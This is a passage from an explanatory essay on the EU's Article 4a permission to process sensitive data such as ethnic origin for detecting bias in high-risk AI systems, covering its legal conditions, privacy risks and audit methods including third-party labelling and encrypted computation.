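Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Commission wanted to require only necessity, but legislators restored the test of strict necessity. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in January 2026, according to National Law Review. The stricter test could matter to a lender that can measure a gap well enough with 2,000 volunteers, because it would struggle to show that recording the ethnic origin of all 50,000 customers is strictly necessary.

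Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. This package is separate from the pending amendments to the GDPR. The duty to look for bias in high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and hiring software, will apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, lenders and employers may use the permission to prepare.

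Some of the conditions make auditing harder. A company that deletes the data after correcting a model cannot use them to check the next version, and the same bias may return when the company retrains the model on data from new customers. The ban on access by other parties could also keep out independent auditors, although it is unclear whether it covers an auditor who works under the company's instructions. Article 4a also does not specify how companies should test. Ceccon and colleagues criticised the earlier rules for requiring companies to detect bias without saying how.

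### Did the GDPR need an exception?

In 2023 Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the GDPR often prevented organisations from using special category data to test for discrimination. People who need a job or a loan may not consent freely, and most organisations had no law that let them rely on the exception for substantial public interest. The UK has such a law, which allows organisations to use data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, subject to safeguards.

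The GDPR was arguably flexible enough without an EU-wide permission. Consent can work if the survey is truly optional and separate from the decision, but applicants who distrust the company will not consent, and an audit of volunteers may miss the people the company treats worst. National legislators could also have followed the British example, though separate laws would leave a company that operates in ten countries with ten sets of rules.

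It is debatable whether Article 4a is an exception in its own right or whether a company must also find one in the GDPR. The article's conditions apply "in addition to" the GDPR's provisions, which suggests that the company needs both. But the preamble calls the article a legal basis, describes bias detection as a substantial public interest and says that the safeguards ensure compliance with the GDPR's exception for such interests. Reading the article as an exception in its own right is more convincing, because a permission that applied only to companies that already had one would achieve little. The GDPR's other duties, such as telling people how their data will be used, still apply.

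### Is it safer not to know?

The strongest reason not to collect sensitive data is that someone may later use it for another purpose. In the Second World War, German occupiers used Dutch population registers, which recorded religion, to find Jewish residents. More recently, the Dutch tax authority used nationality to select parents for fraud checks. A firewall inside a company protects applicants only while its managers respect it, and a hacker or a future government may ignore it.

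Mistrust can also make the data less accurate. Suppose the lender in the last example surveys all 2,000 applicants after its decisions. Half of those it approved reply, but only a quarter of those it refused do. Among those who reply, the approval rate is 78 per cent for A and 92 per cent for B, so the measured gap is 14 points instead of 22. Asking before the decision avoids this distortion, but applicants may then suspect that their answers will affect the result.

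Broad ethnic categories can hide discrimination. If a lender approves 90 per cent of its Indian applicants and 60 per cent of an equal number of Vietnamese applicants, the approval rate for "Asian" applicants is 75 per cent, which may match the rate for everyone else. Finer categories would show the difference, but they produce small groups whose results vary more by chance and whose members are easier to identify. People of mixed origin may not fit any category.

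Not having sensitive data also harms people, and they cannot see the harm themselves. A company that has never measured a gap between groups has no reason to look for a fairer model. Researchers could detect the bias in the US hospital software, and transplant centres could restore Black patients' lost waiting time, only because hospitals had recorded race. These cases justify collecting some sensitive data, but not letting every decision-maker keep a permanent record of everyone's origin.

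### Audits that keep the data away from the decision-maker

Researchers can audit a company without sensitive data about real applicants by submitting fictitious applications that differ only in the name, as Agan and Starr did with employers. This shows whether the company reacts to a name, but not whether its rules disadvantage real applicants.

A voluntary survey can cover just a sample. If a lender approves 70 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of another, 2,000 replies from each group would usually be enough to estimate the gap to within about 3 percentage points. With 400 replies from each, the margin is 6 to 7 points, which is too wide to distinguish the 5-point gap from chance.

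A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data and give the company only the results. Airbnb, whose hosts can decline many booking requests, has run a system like this in the United States since 2020. It sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside contractor, whose staff record the race they perceive. Before Airbnb analyses the labels with booking data, it makes the records less detailed so that nobody can link a label to a particular guest. Guests can opt out.

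In 2021, Airbnb guests whom a contractor perceived as white from their names and photos succeeded in 94.1 per cent of their attempts to book, compared with 91.4 per cent for guests it perceived as Black. Airbnb responded partly by letting more guests book without a host's approval. Perceived race is suitable for detecting discrimination by hosts because they also see a guest's name and photo. It would suit a lender less well if the disparity came from postcodes or credit histories, because the people affected may not look like members of the disadvantaged group.

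Encrypted computation can remove the need to trust one organisation with all the data. Suppose an employer pays its female staff 3 million dollars a year. It splits this into two numbers that look random, such as 7.4 million and minus 4.4 million, and sends one to each of two computers. Other employers do the same. Each computer adds up its numbers, and adding the two sums gives the total that all the employers pay their female staff. Neither computer's operator can work out what any one employer pays unless the two operators pool the individual numbers.

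Boston employers have used a system based on this idea, built by researchers at Boston University, to compare the pay of men and women. In 2016, data from 69 employers with about 113,000 workers showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. Employers could contribute payroll data that they would not have published or given to a competitor. But the system could not check whether their figures were correct, and a combined result does not show which employer pays women less.

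A lender could use the same technique if it held the loan decisions and another organisation held the applicants' ethnic origins. The computers would reveal only the approval rate for each group. In 2018 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues designed a method that lets a company and a regulator train or check a model on encrypted sensitive data that neither can read. Someone must still persuade applicants to disclose their ethnic origin, and results for very small groups can still expose individuals.

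In the EU, the other organisation would also need its own legal ground for holding the data. Article 4a covers only providers and users of AI systems, so an independent auditor would probably have to rely on explicit consent. If the lender collected the answers itself under Article 4a, it might be unable to pass them to the auditor, because the article requires that no other party have access. Yet giving the data to the auditor might protect applicants better than leaving it with the lender.
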